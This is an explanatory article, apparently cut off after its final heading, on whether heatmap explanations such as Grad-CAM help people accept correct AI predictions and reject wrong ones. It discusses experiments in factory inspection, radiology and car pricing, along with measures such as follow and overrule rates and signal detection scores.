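# Do heatmap explanations help people follow correct AI predictions and overrule wrong ones?

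## What a heatmap explanation shows and why it might help

A heatmap explanation, also called a saliency map, is a coloured overlay on an image or text that shows which parts most influenced an AI's prediction. Usually, warm colours mark those parts and blue marks the rest. Heatmaps belong to explainable AI, a set of methods meant to show people how a system gets from its input to its output.

Suppose an inspector at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, is checking a printed circuit board. The screen shows a photograph of the board and, for reference, one of a faultless board of the same type. It also shows a quality score between 0 (almost certainly defective) and 100 (almost certainly faultless). This board scores 62, and the inspector knows that a score below 90 suggests a defect. A heatmap colours most of the photograph blue but one component orange and red. The inspector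 has about ten seconds to click "approve" or "reject". Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave this task to factory workers, some of whom saw the heatmap with the score while the others saw the score without the heatmap.

An inspector who sees only the score and finds nothing wrong with the board has little basis for deciding whether to accept the AI's prediction or ignore it. The highlighted patch shows the inspector where to look.

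### What the classifier puts out and what the heatmap adds

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a number for each class. Senoner and colleagues ran a second experiment with radiologists and chest X-rays, using a network that outputs a probability for each of ten labels, including lung lesion, fluid around the lung and support devices such as tubes. A threshold turns each probability into a prediction, such as lesion or no lesion. They chose the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases) on a separate set of images. They then rescaled the output so that the radiologists also saw a score from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 90.

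The heatmap is computed from the same image as the score. It adds a location without changing the score or taking any new measurement of the lung or the board. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, points out that such maps show where in the image the AI found its information, but not how it used that information. A red patch on a capacitor could mean a wrong part, a part soldered in the wrong way round, or a speck of dust.

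### Grad-CAM, step by step

The heatmaps on the X-rays came from Grad-CAM, one of the most common heatmap methods. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, which slide many small filters across an image in successive layers. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the later layers tend to respond to whole parts of objects, such as an ear or a wheel. After the last convolutional layer, many networks mix all the grids together to compute the class scores, which loses the layout of the image. Grad-CAM uses that last layer because its grids capture the most abstract content while still recording where it appears in the image.

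The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the network. This yields a raw score $y^c$ for the class of interest $c$, say "lung lesion", and the feature maps $A^k$, where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. Grad-CAM then computes the gradient of the score with respect to each of these values, that is, how fast the score would rise if that one value went up slightly. It averages the gradients over all $Z$ positions in a channel, which leaves a single weight per channel:

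$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that the class score tends to go up as the channel gets stronger, and a negative weight means that it tends to go down. The next step multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the maps together position by position, and replaces every negative total with zero (the function ReLU in the formula does this):

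$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose a network has two channels with weights 0.5 and −0.25. At one position the channels have the values 4 and 2, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and the position gets a warm colour. At another position the values are 0 and 4, so the total is −1. ReLU turns this into 0, and the position stays blue. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because those positions probably belong to other classes. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted areas outside the object in question.

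In the two networks used most in the Grad-CAM paper, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14, so the whole image gets 196 values. Interpolation stretches these over the full image, and a colour scale turns them into a heatmap. The soft, rounded contours of a Grad-CAM patch come from the stretching, so they do not trace the edge of anything the network detected, and a patch can easily be much larger than the lesion under it.

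Each heatmap explains the score for one class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat when the class is "tiger cat" and the dog when the class is "boxer". In its standard form, the map shows only the areas that raised that class's score. A radiologist can therefore see which areas raised the lesion score, but can't tell an area that lowered it from one that made no difference.

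### Other kinds of heatmap

Integrated gradients works pixel by pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline without any content, for images usually a black picture, and turn it into the real image in 20 to 300 small steps. The contribution of pixel $i$ is its total change in brightness multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

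$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output, $x$ is the image and $x'$ is the baseline. The contributions, some of them negative, add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Grad-CAM lacks. The resulting heatmap shows scattered fine points rather than the blob that Grad-CAM produces.

Senoner and colleagues used another kind of heatmap, an anomaly map, for the circuit boards. Their algorithm compares each new board with photographs of faultless ones. The quality score expresses the overall similarity, and the heatmap colours each spot by how far it departs from the faultless pattern. A highlighted patch marks what is unusual about the board, whereas a Grad-CAM patch marks what raised the score of a class. Both appear as red on blue, but the difference affects what a person can do with the patch. An inspector can compare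 it with the reference photograph, but a radiologist has no faultless version of the patient's lungs for comparison.

In text, the overlay colours words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME, which deletes words at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to those changes. It then colours the words with the largest weights. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) highlighted words in beer reviews using weights taken directly from the classifier, which was simple enough to allow this. Readers of these highlights face the same limit that Müller describes for images. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of AI that detects fake reviews, participants asked for notes on why particular words mattered.

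### The claim and its rival

The case for showing heatmaps to decision-makers depends on two claims, which Senoner and colleagues state as their hypothesis. Both claims are relative to a prediction-only condition, in which people see the AI's prediction or score without a heatmap.

- When the AI is right, people with a heatmap go along with it more often. Their follow rate, the share of correct predictions that they accept, goes up.
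- When the AI is wrong, people with a heatmap reject its prediction more often. Their overrule rate, the share of wrong predictions that they reject, goes up as well.

Heatmaps should reduce both underreliance, which means rejecting a correct prediction, and overreliance, which means accepting a wrong one.

A heatmap might help because people know things the AI does not, and it shows them where to apply that knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that people usually have prior knowledge of the subject and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons behind it. Sundararajan and colleagues expected that a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a recommendation could learn a model's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them. On the factory floor, the inspector could compare the component under the patch with the reference photograph, see that it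 is the wrong one, and reject a board that might otherwise have passed. If the component is fine, the inspector could attribute the low score to a reflection and approve the board.

This reasoning applies less well to a third case, in which the AI misses a defect. The score is then high, and there may be no patch on the faulty part. Without a patch, the inspector has no highlighted area to check, and a uniformly blue board could discourage a closer look.

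Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it got 94% of a held-out test set right. But when they looked at the explanation for one post, the highlighted words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. ("Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.) This is clearly a bad reason for a prediction, and a good argument against using the classifier elsewhere. On posts from the same collection, though, it mostly led to the right answer, so a reader who rejected every prediction that rested on "Posting" would have rejected mainly correct ones. A heatmap can therefore expose a poor model without helping people identify its wrong predictions, and the two-part claim is about identifying them.

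The rival expectation is that heatmaps increase people's general readiness to agree, meaning their tendency to accept AI predictions whether these are right or wrong. A warm patch on a component looks like a finding, so an inspector with ten seconds may take it as a sign that the AI is right and click "reject" without much comparison. If that happens, the follow rate goes up and the overrule rate goes down, but discrimination, which is how well people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, does not improve.

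The way Grad-CAM works partly supports this expectation. It can produce a map for any class, and the highlighted patch tends to cover whatever in the image best supports that class. Selvaraju and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about pictures on a photograph of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The patch covered the lower, red part for the answer "red", the cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". A person who saw only one of these maps with its answer would find nothing odd in it. They also made maps for photographs that a network had misclassified and remarked that, with the maps, "these mistakes seem justifiable". They meant this in the method's favour, since it showed that the failures had reasons, but a map that makes a mistake seem justifiable is worrying for someone whose job is to catch mistakes.

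Word highlights can mislead in a similar way. Bansal and colleagues describe a beer review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. If only the opening is highlighted, a reader can easily stop there without weighing the ending. In their experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Which expectation comes true probably depends on how easily a person can check the marked spot. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let someone verify the prediction, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. If a heatmap marks a wrong component, a person can check it at a glance against a photograph of the right one. If it marks a faint shadow on an X-ray, the radiologist knows where to look, but deciding whether the shadow is a lesion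 is as hard as before.

### Who relies on the claim

The question matters most in medicine, because guidance there already treats explanation as part of what makes an AI trustworthy. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) includes "transparency, explainability, and intelligibility" among its six core principles. Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) also make explainability one of six principles for medical AI in *FUTURE-AI*, a guideline by 117 experts from 50 countries. As *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* notes, the guideline recommends that developers discuss how explainable a system needs to be before they build it, but does not mandate explainability. Neither set of principles singles out heatmaps, but a heatmap is an obvious way to meet them for medical images.

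Practitioners seem to want the same thing. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* surveyed people with a stake in dental care in Romania and found that 87.8% of respondents would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning. A heatmap meets this demand for verification only if the two-part claim holds.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, have begun to work out how to test such features. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) expect explanations to let doctors compare the AI's reasoning with their own clinical judgment. They propose four criteria: whether the explanation stays stable when the image changes slightly, matches what an expert would mark, reflects how the model actually works, and improves the user's performance. In a case study on synthetic mammograms, they assessed two heatmap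 methods on the first three criteria.

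## How experiments separate following correct advice from overruling wrong advice

To test the two-part claim, researchers need cases to which they already know the right answer. They can then sort the AI's predictions into correct and wrong ones and look at what people did with each kind. In a yes-or-no task, every case ends in one of four ways:

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrules the AI |
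|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| **AI is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision |

This works only when there are two possible answers, because a doctor choosing among twenty diagnoses can rightly reject the AI's suggestion and still pick another wrong one.

### Why accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Most experiments report accuracy, the share of final decisions that were right. If $p$ is the accuracy of the AI on its own, then in a yes-or-no task

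$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{follow rate} + (1-p) \times \text{overrule rate}$$

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so $p$ = 0.9. Without heatmaps, people follow 80% of the correct predictions and overrule 50% of the wrong ones. They make 720 + 50 = 770 right decisions, an accuracy of 77%. With heatmaps, they follow 90% and overrule 40%, which makes 810 + 40 = 850 right decisions, or 85%. Accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but people now accept 60 of the AI's 100 wrong predictions, up from 50.

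The gain in accuracy depends on $p$, the share of AI predictions that are correct. If the follow rate rises by ten points and the overrule rate falls by ten, accuracy changes by 10 × (2$p$ − 1) points. The gain is eight points at $p$ = 0.9 and five at $p$ = 0.75. At $p$ = 0.5, accuracy stays at 65%. If the AI is wrong more often than right, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) considers people who cannot tell correct predictions from wrong ones at all. They accept the same share $A$ of both, so their follow rate is $A$ and their overrule rate is 1 − $A$. The formula then gives an expected accuracy of (1 − $p$) + (2$p$ − 1)$A$. If the AI is right more than half the time, expected accuracy rises as people accept more predictions. At $A$ = 1 it equals the AI's own accuracy, and people overrule none of its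 wrong predictions. A heatmap that only made people accept more predictions would therefore pass a test of accuracy with any reasonably good AI.

The same paper gives a hypothetical example of an AI that is right 70% of the time. Without explanations, people follow a random half of its predictions and get 50% of their decisions right. Two different explanations each raise this to 60%, so they look equally good if only accuracy is measured. With the first, people follow only 30% of the predictions, all of them correct, so they overrule every wrong prediction but also many correct ones. With the second, they follow 90% and reject only correct predictions, so they overrule none of the wrong ones.

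Accuracy also counts every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. If a study reports the follow rate and the overrule rate separately, readers can decide how much weight to give each.

### Discrimination and general readiness to agree

When one rate rises and the other falls, it is unclear whether people have become better judges of the AI or just more willing to accept its predictions. Psychologists' standard tool for separating these two explanations is signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people looking for errors in an AI's output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, then used it to analyse how people accept and reject AI advice.

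The theory assumes that each prediction gives a person some impression of how right it looks. Correct predictions look more right on average, but the impressions vary, so the bell curve for correct predictions overlaps with the one for wrong predictions. The person accepts a prediction whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. General readiness to agree, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

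$$d' = z(\text{follow rate}) - z(1 - \text{overrule rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{follow rate}) + z(1 - \text{overrule rate})\right]$$

The term 1 − overrule rate is the share of wrong predictions that people accept. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $z$(0.5) = 0, $z$(0.8) = 0.84 and $z$(0.9) = 1.28. A $d'$ of zero means people accept wrong predictions as often as correct ones. The value of $c$ is negative when people lean towards accepting predictions and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

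In the example with 1,000 cases, people without heatmaps have a $d'$ of 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and a $c$ of −0.42. With heatmaps, they accept 60% of the wrong predictions, and $z$(0.6) = 0.25, so $d'$ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and $c$ is −0.77. Discrimination improves a little, even though people catch fewer errors, and readiness to agree rises a lot. If discrimination had stayed at 0.84 and people had only lowered their threshold for agreeing until they followed 90% of the correct predictions, they would have overruled 33% of the wrong ones and reached an accuracy of 84.3%. A lower threshold alone could therefore produce about seven of the eight points of improvement.

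Small changes in $d'$ should be interpreted with some caution because the measure assumes bell curves of equal width. In this example, a cruder index, the follow rate minus the share of wrong predictions accepted, is 30 points both before and after.

The right value for $c$ depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task and on how bad each mistake would be. Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is better, and can reduce it when the person is better. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also considers the harm from each mistake and defines overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. A radiologist who thinks missing a cancer is far worse than ordering a needless follow-up scan should be more reluctant to accept an all-clear from the AI than a prediction of cancer.

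### An experiment on used-car prices

A recent experiment shows that a favourable headline number can be a poor guide to how well people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts determined the right answers. GPT-5.1, a language model that can also read images, predicted the answer for each car from its photographs and specifications. All participants saw this overall prediction. Some also saw separate predictions based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw short written explanations, and some saw both. None of the explanations were heatmaps, so the results are not direct evidence about heatmaps.

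The table gives the results for the four groups of 60 people. The values of $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from the pooled rates in each group.

| What participants saw | Follow rate | Overrule rate | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall prediction only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| With written explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
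| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

The main outcome in the paper is "appropriate reliance", which Mishra and colleagues defined as the correctness of the final decision. This is the same as accuracy, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that people got better at knowing when to rely on the AI. The score rose from 61.8% with the overall prediction only to 66.9% with both additions. The AI was right on 75% of the cars, so a participant who always agreed with it would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups.

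Meanwhile, the overrule rate fell from 43.8% (105 of 240 wrong predictions) in the group that saw only the overall prediction to 35.4% (85 of 240) in the group that also saw both additions. Participants were poor throughout at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and this barely changed. If the AI had been right on half of the cars and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have risen from 55.8% to 56.4%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the richer displays made people agree more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

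The fall in overruling is less certain than the rise in following. Across the four groups, responses to correct predictions differed clearly (p = 0.0008), but responses to wrong ones did not differ detectably (p = 0.218). In pooled comparisons, separate verdicts lowered the overrule rate from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04), and written explanations raised the follow rate from 69.9% to 74.6%. Overruling also fell with written explanations, from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that drop could easily be chance.

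The separate verdicts had an effect only on cars where the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. For those cars, the overrule rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts matched, so a match was no evidence that the AI was right. Participants apparently treated it as confirmation. A heatmap that highlights a plausible area could have the same effect, although this experiment cannot show that it does.

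### What a first answer adds

Participants in the car experiment saw the AI's prediction before giving their only answer for each car. If a participant and the AI both answered "overpriced", researchers can't tell whether the participant followed the advice or would have given that answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's own judgment already matches the AI's advice. Many experiments therefore ask for a first answer, then show the prediction and let people revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance objectively, and 20 of them used this design.

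First answers make new measures possible. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. A switch can be a good or a bad move, though, so Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that keep the two apart. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes them out:

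- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person ends up with the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays and the AI is right on 90 of them. On 72 of those 90, the radiologist's first answer is also right, and the radiologist keeps it. On the other 18, the radiologist's first answer is wrong, and the radiologist switches to the AI's answer on 6. The AI is wrong on the remaining 10 X-rays. The radiologist's first answer is right on 7 of these, and the radiologist keeps it on 5 and switches to the AI's wrong answer on 2. On the last 3, the radiologist's first answer is the same wrong answer as the AI's, and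 the radiologist keeps it.

The follow rate is 78 out of 90, or 87%, and the overrule rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. These rates give a $d'$ of 1.11 and a $c$ of −0.56, which suggest that the radiologist agrees readily and judges the AI fairly well. But most of that apparent skill at judging the AI is skill at reading X-rays. When only disagreements are counted, RAIR is 6 out of 18, or 33%, and RSR is 5 out of 7, or 71%, which give a $d'$ of just 0.14 and a $c$ of +0.50. The radiologist is therefore reluctant to take advice and almost unable to tell when to take it.

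Real people behave much like this. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own right answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

An experiment that doesn't collect first answers can still show whether heatmaps affect $d'$ if it compares a heatmap group with a prediction-only group. If the groups are equally good at the task, their own knowledge should raise $d'$ about equally in both, and any remaining difference comes from the heatmap.

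Studies need to report RAIR and RSR together, for the same reason they need to report both the follow rate and the overrule rate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that showed only which features mattered, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. If the paper had reported only RAIR, readers could have concluded that the examples simply helped.

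People's first answers can also be used to estimate how well they could have done with the AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with a benchmark, the best performance possible from combining the information in their own answers and the AI's predictions. If that benchmark is barely above the AI's own accuracy, even a perfect heatmap could not have helped people do much better than the AI alone by combining the two answers.

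RAIR and RSR leave out cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, like the last three X-rays above. This matters for heatmaps because their defenders hope they will help people notice such mistakes. If a heatmap highlights a scratch on the film and the radiologist realises that both of them were wrong, the plain overrule rate counts the correction, but RAIR and RSR do not.

### Comparison groups

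On any measure, the result depends on what the heatmap group is compared with. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, one of the datasets Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people working alone got 51% of the reviews right, and the AI got 87%. Because the AI was so much more accurate, almost any way of showing people its answer should improve their results. If researchers compared people given heatmaps with people working alone, they would attribute the effect of seeing the AI's answer to the heatmap.

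A prediction-only group removes this bias, but it cannot show whether people with an AI and a heatmap do better than people without any AI, which a hospital would presumably want to know before buying the system. Studies that also include a group without AI can answer both questions. Lai and Tan also gave one group the prediction with a random heatmap. If people follow the AI just as much with a random heatmap as with a real one, the information in the heatmap is not what persuades them.

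Researchers also have to decide whether to put different people in each condition or test the same people under every condition. With separate groups, one group may happen to be more skilled than another. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, deals with this by comparing how much accuracy changed between people's first and final answers in each group. Separate groups also need many participants. With 60 people per group, Mishra and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about six percentage points between two single groups, and a lower chance of detecting smaller differences.

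If an experiment gives AI advice to one group but not the other, and doesn't record people's answers before they see the advice, researchers must estimate how often people took it. Berger and colleagues do this case by case. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI on a case and 30% of advised people do, they infer that a quarter of those who would have disagreed changed their minds. They count any movement away from the AI as zero, so random differences between the groups don't cancel out and can look like advice-taking.

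Testing the same people under every condition controls for differences in skill, but the order of conditions can bias the result. Berger and colleagues describe a skin-cancer study by Chanda and colleagues in which 116 clinicians diagnosed the same lesions three times, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with explanations that included Grad-CAM heatmaps. Any improvement in the last round might come from the heatmaps or from seeing the lesion a third time, while fatigue could make performance worse. Reverberi and colleagues, who tested AI advice on colonoscopy videos, left at least two weeks between sessions so that doctors had time to forget the cases. A gap reduces memory effects but not practice effects, which randomizing the order helps to address.

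### The AI's errors

The overrule rate depends heavily on which errors people see. Some researchers use errors that a real AI made. Others plant errors by showing a prediction they know is wrong, as some mammography experiments have done. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 7 of the 22 studies simulated the AI. Planting errors lets researchers control their number and severity, but the planted errors may be unlike real ones. If researchers flip the label on an easy case, people will probably notice, and the overrule rate will be higher than it would be in practice. Researchers also need a heatmap to show with the planted error. A map made for the correct prediction may clash with the flipped label, and one drawn by hand may be more or less convincing than anything a network would produce.

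AIs tend to make real errors on cases that people also find hard. In cases where one person had disagreed with a wrong AI prediction, Berger and colleagues found that a second person who had not seen the prediction gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time. But a good AI makes few real errors, so researchers often select cases to get enough of them. Mishra and colleagues used real errors made by GPT-5.1 but chose the cars so that exactly a quarter of the predictions were wrong. If an AI is wrong much more often in an experiment than in daily use, participants may become warier than its real users would be.

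With too few errors, on the other hand, the results are mostly noise. Each participant in the car experiment saw about four wrong predictions, so overruling one more raised that person's overrule rate by about 25 percentage points. All the wrong predictions came from 16 cars, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about errors in general. In a short test, a person can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten cases, a person who follows seven of its predictions at random and overrules the other three has an 18% chance of getting more cases right than the AI.

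$d'$ is also less reliable when people see few wrong predictions. A person who overrules all four wrong predictions has accepted 0% of them, and $z$(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction, which adds one half to the count and one to the total. Zero out of four becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%, and $z$ is −1.28. If the person overruled all of 40 wrong predictions, the corrected share would be 1.2% and $z$ about −2.25. Two people who overrule every wrong prediction can therefore get very different scores because one of them saw more, so researchers should compare only groups that saw similar numbers of wrong predictions.

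### One answer or two, and feedback

Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's prediction changes the task. They may stick with that answer, which would lower the follow rate and raise the overrule rate. They also have to think about each case themselves, which may protect them from AI errors they would otherwise have accepted. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues and found that people who gave a first answer followed the AI less and were less accurate than people who saw its prediction from the start.

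In many workplaces, people see the prediction from the start. The inspectors in Zug saw the score together with the board, so a two-step experiment could underestimate how strongly a heatmap would influence them. A one-step experiment is closer to their situation, but it cannot distinguish between people following the advice and people giving the answer they would have given anyway.

Some experiments tell participants after each case whether they were right. Bansal and colleagues did this in their experiment with beer reviews, but Mishra and colleagues did not. This feedback can change how people rely on an AI, because they can learn where it tends to fail. If a heatmap helps them spot the pattern in its failures, an experiment without feedback will not measure that benefit. But a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was a tumour, or never find out, so a benefit that depends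 on immediate feedback may not appear in the clinic.

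## Whether a heatmap contains the information needed to spot an error

A heatmap can reveal a wrong prediction by looking odd, such as when it highlights the label at the edge of an X-ray instead of the lung. It can also look sensible and draw the viewer's attention to evidence in the image that the AI is wrong. Researchers can test for odd-looking maps without recruiting participants, by comparing the maps of correct and wrong predictions. Whether a sensible-looking map helps depends on what the viewer knows, but theory can narrow down the cases in which it could help.

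### Why the viewer has to supply the knowledge

Heatmap methods compute a map from the model and the image, without using the right answer. Given the model and the image, the map is therefore statistically independent of the right answer. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) use this fact to prove that such an explanation cannot help people recognise errors any better than the prediction alone does, unless they have some knowledge of the task. The theorem assumes that the prediction already uses all the information the model has about the right answer.

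Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The AI highlights the word "basketball" and predicts "sports". The alien can learn that the AI links this string of characters with sports, but can't tell whether the text is about sports.

Doctors and inspectors know more than the alien, and according to Chen and colleagues, they can use that knowledge to judge relevance (whether the marked feature has anything to do with the answer) and mechanism (whether the feature points to this answer). A heatmap shows where the relevant features are but not how they led to the answer, so it helps people judge relevance more than mechanism. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints two essentially identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the class "Siberian husky"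 and the other "transverse flute". Rudin adds that developers tend to show only the map for the correct class, so readers don't find out that the map for a wrong one would have looked just as good.

### Explanations that let people check an answer

Fok and co-author Daniel Weld tie the value of an explanation to whether it helps people verify the AI's answer, and they illustrate this with mazes. An AI predicts that a maze has a way out and draws the path. People can follow that path in seconds, without the long search needed to find one, and can easily see if it runs through a wall. But a bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit isn't enough to check the answer, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

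Whether people can use highlights to check a prediction depends more on the question than on the type of explanation. A highlighted phrase in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise isn't enough to check whether a film review is positive, because the rest of the review may be negative, as in the beer review that ends with criticism.

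Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's predictions and confidence. Neither of the two image-classification experiments with heatmaps found such a gain. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and the tasks in the five verifiable cases were all mazes or question answering, which differ from reading X-rays in many other ways.

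Fok and Weld see two common obstacles with explanations that mark important features. The AI may make a wrong prediction for a reason that seems credible, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It may also make a correct prediction for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the prediction. Someone who avoids this mistake still has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

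### What a viewer could learn from each kind of error

Suppose an AI reports a nodule in a healthy lung, and the heatmap highlights the shadow of a nipple, which can look like a nodule. A radiologist who looks there may recognise the shadow and overrule the AI. Heatmaps are probably most useful for catching this kind of error, because the highlighted patch saves a search and the radiologist can judge what lies under it. As with the maze, though, the check works in only one direction. It shows that this shadow is not a nodule, but the radiologist still has to search the rest of the lung. The check is also harder when the patch covers several structures.

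A prediction can still be right when the heatmap shows that it was based on an irrelevant marker. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes how some networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that appear in X-rays from particular hospitals. A red patch on a metal token would look odd to anyone who knows that pneumonia affects the lungs, but the prediction could be correct, as it mostly was when the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2024) describes an X-ray for which a model called RayDINO predicted a fracture because the patient wore a neck brace. The patient did have a fracture, in a collarbone that was only partly in the picture, but the model had overlooked it. A radiologist who rejected the prediction because the heatmap highlighted the brace would have made a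 mistake.

It may not be rare for a heatmap to highlight an artifact when the prediction is correct. For *PulmoX-Net*, another chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correct predictions and noticed that 9 visibly highlighted artifacts. Without the same figure for wrong predictions, it is unclear whether a highlighted artifact is a warning sign.

Other misleading cues do not produce an odd-looking map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images to which they had added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background that indicated the correct answer. The heatmaps usually marked the tag, but none of the four methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blur.

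The maps also marked the tag when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that coloured only the tag, on a scale where two random images score far below 0.1. For hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the network relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 when it did not. A red tag is therefore weak evidence that the network used it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different measure and the more hopeful view that some methods may reveal planted cues even to people who don't know what to look for.

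A heatmap can highlight the right place even when the AI has chosen the wrong class. For example, an AI may mistake a collapsed part of a lung for one filled with fluid. The heatmap correctly highlights the abnormal area, so nothing about it looks odd. To spot the error, the radiologist needs evidence for one diagnosis over the other.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested 16 heatmap methods on a network that sorted brain tumours into lower and higher grades. Every scan contained a tumour, so the only possible mistake was the wrong grade. They scored each map by how much of its colour fell inside the tumour, giving more weight to the types of MRI scan that mattered most to the network. For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores for correct and wrong predictions differed by more than chance would explain. But the scores overlapped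 so much that Jin and colleagues doubted a doctor could use the difference as a warning.

When the AI misses a finding, there is usually no highlighted patch to check, as with a missed defect on a circuit board. Grad-CAM could still produce a map for the unreported finding, so the information might exist even though the screen does not show it.

### Earlier tests of heatmaps

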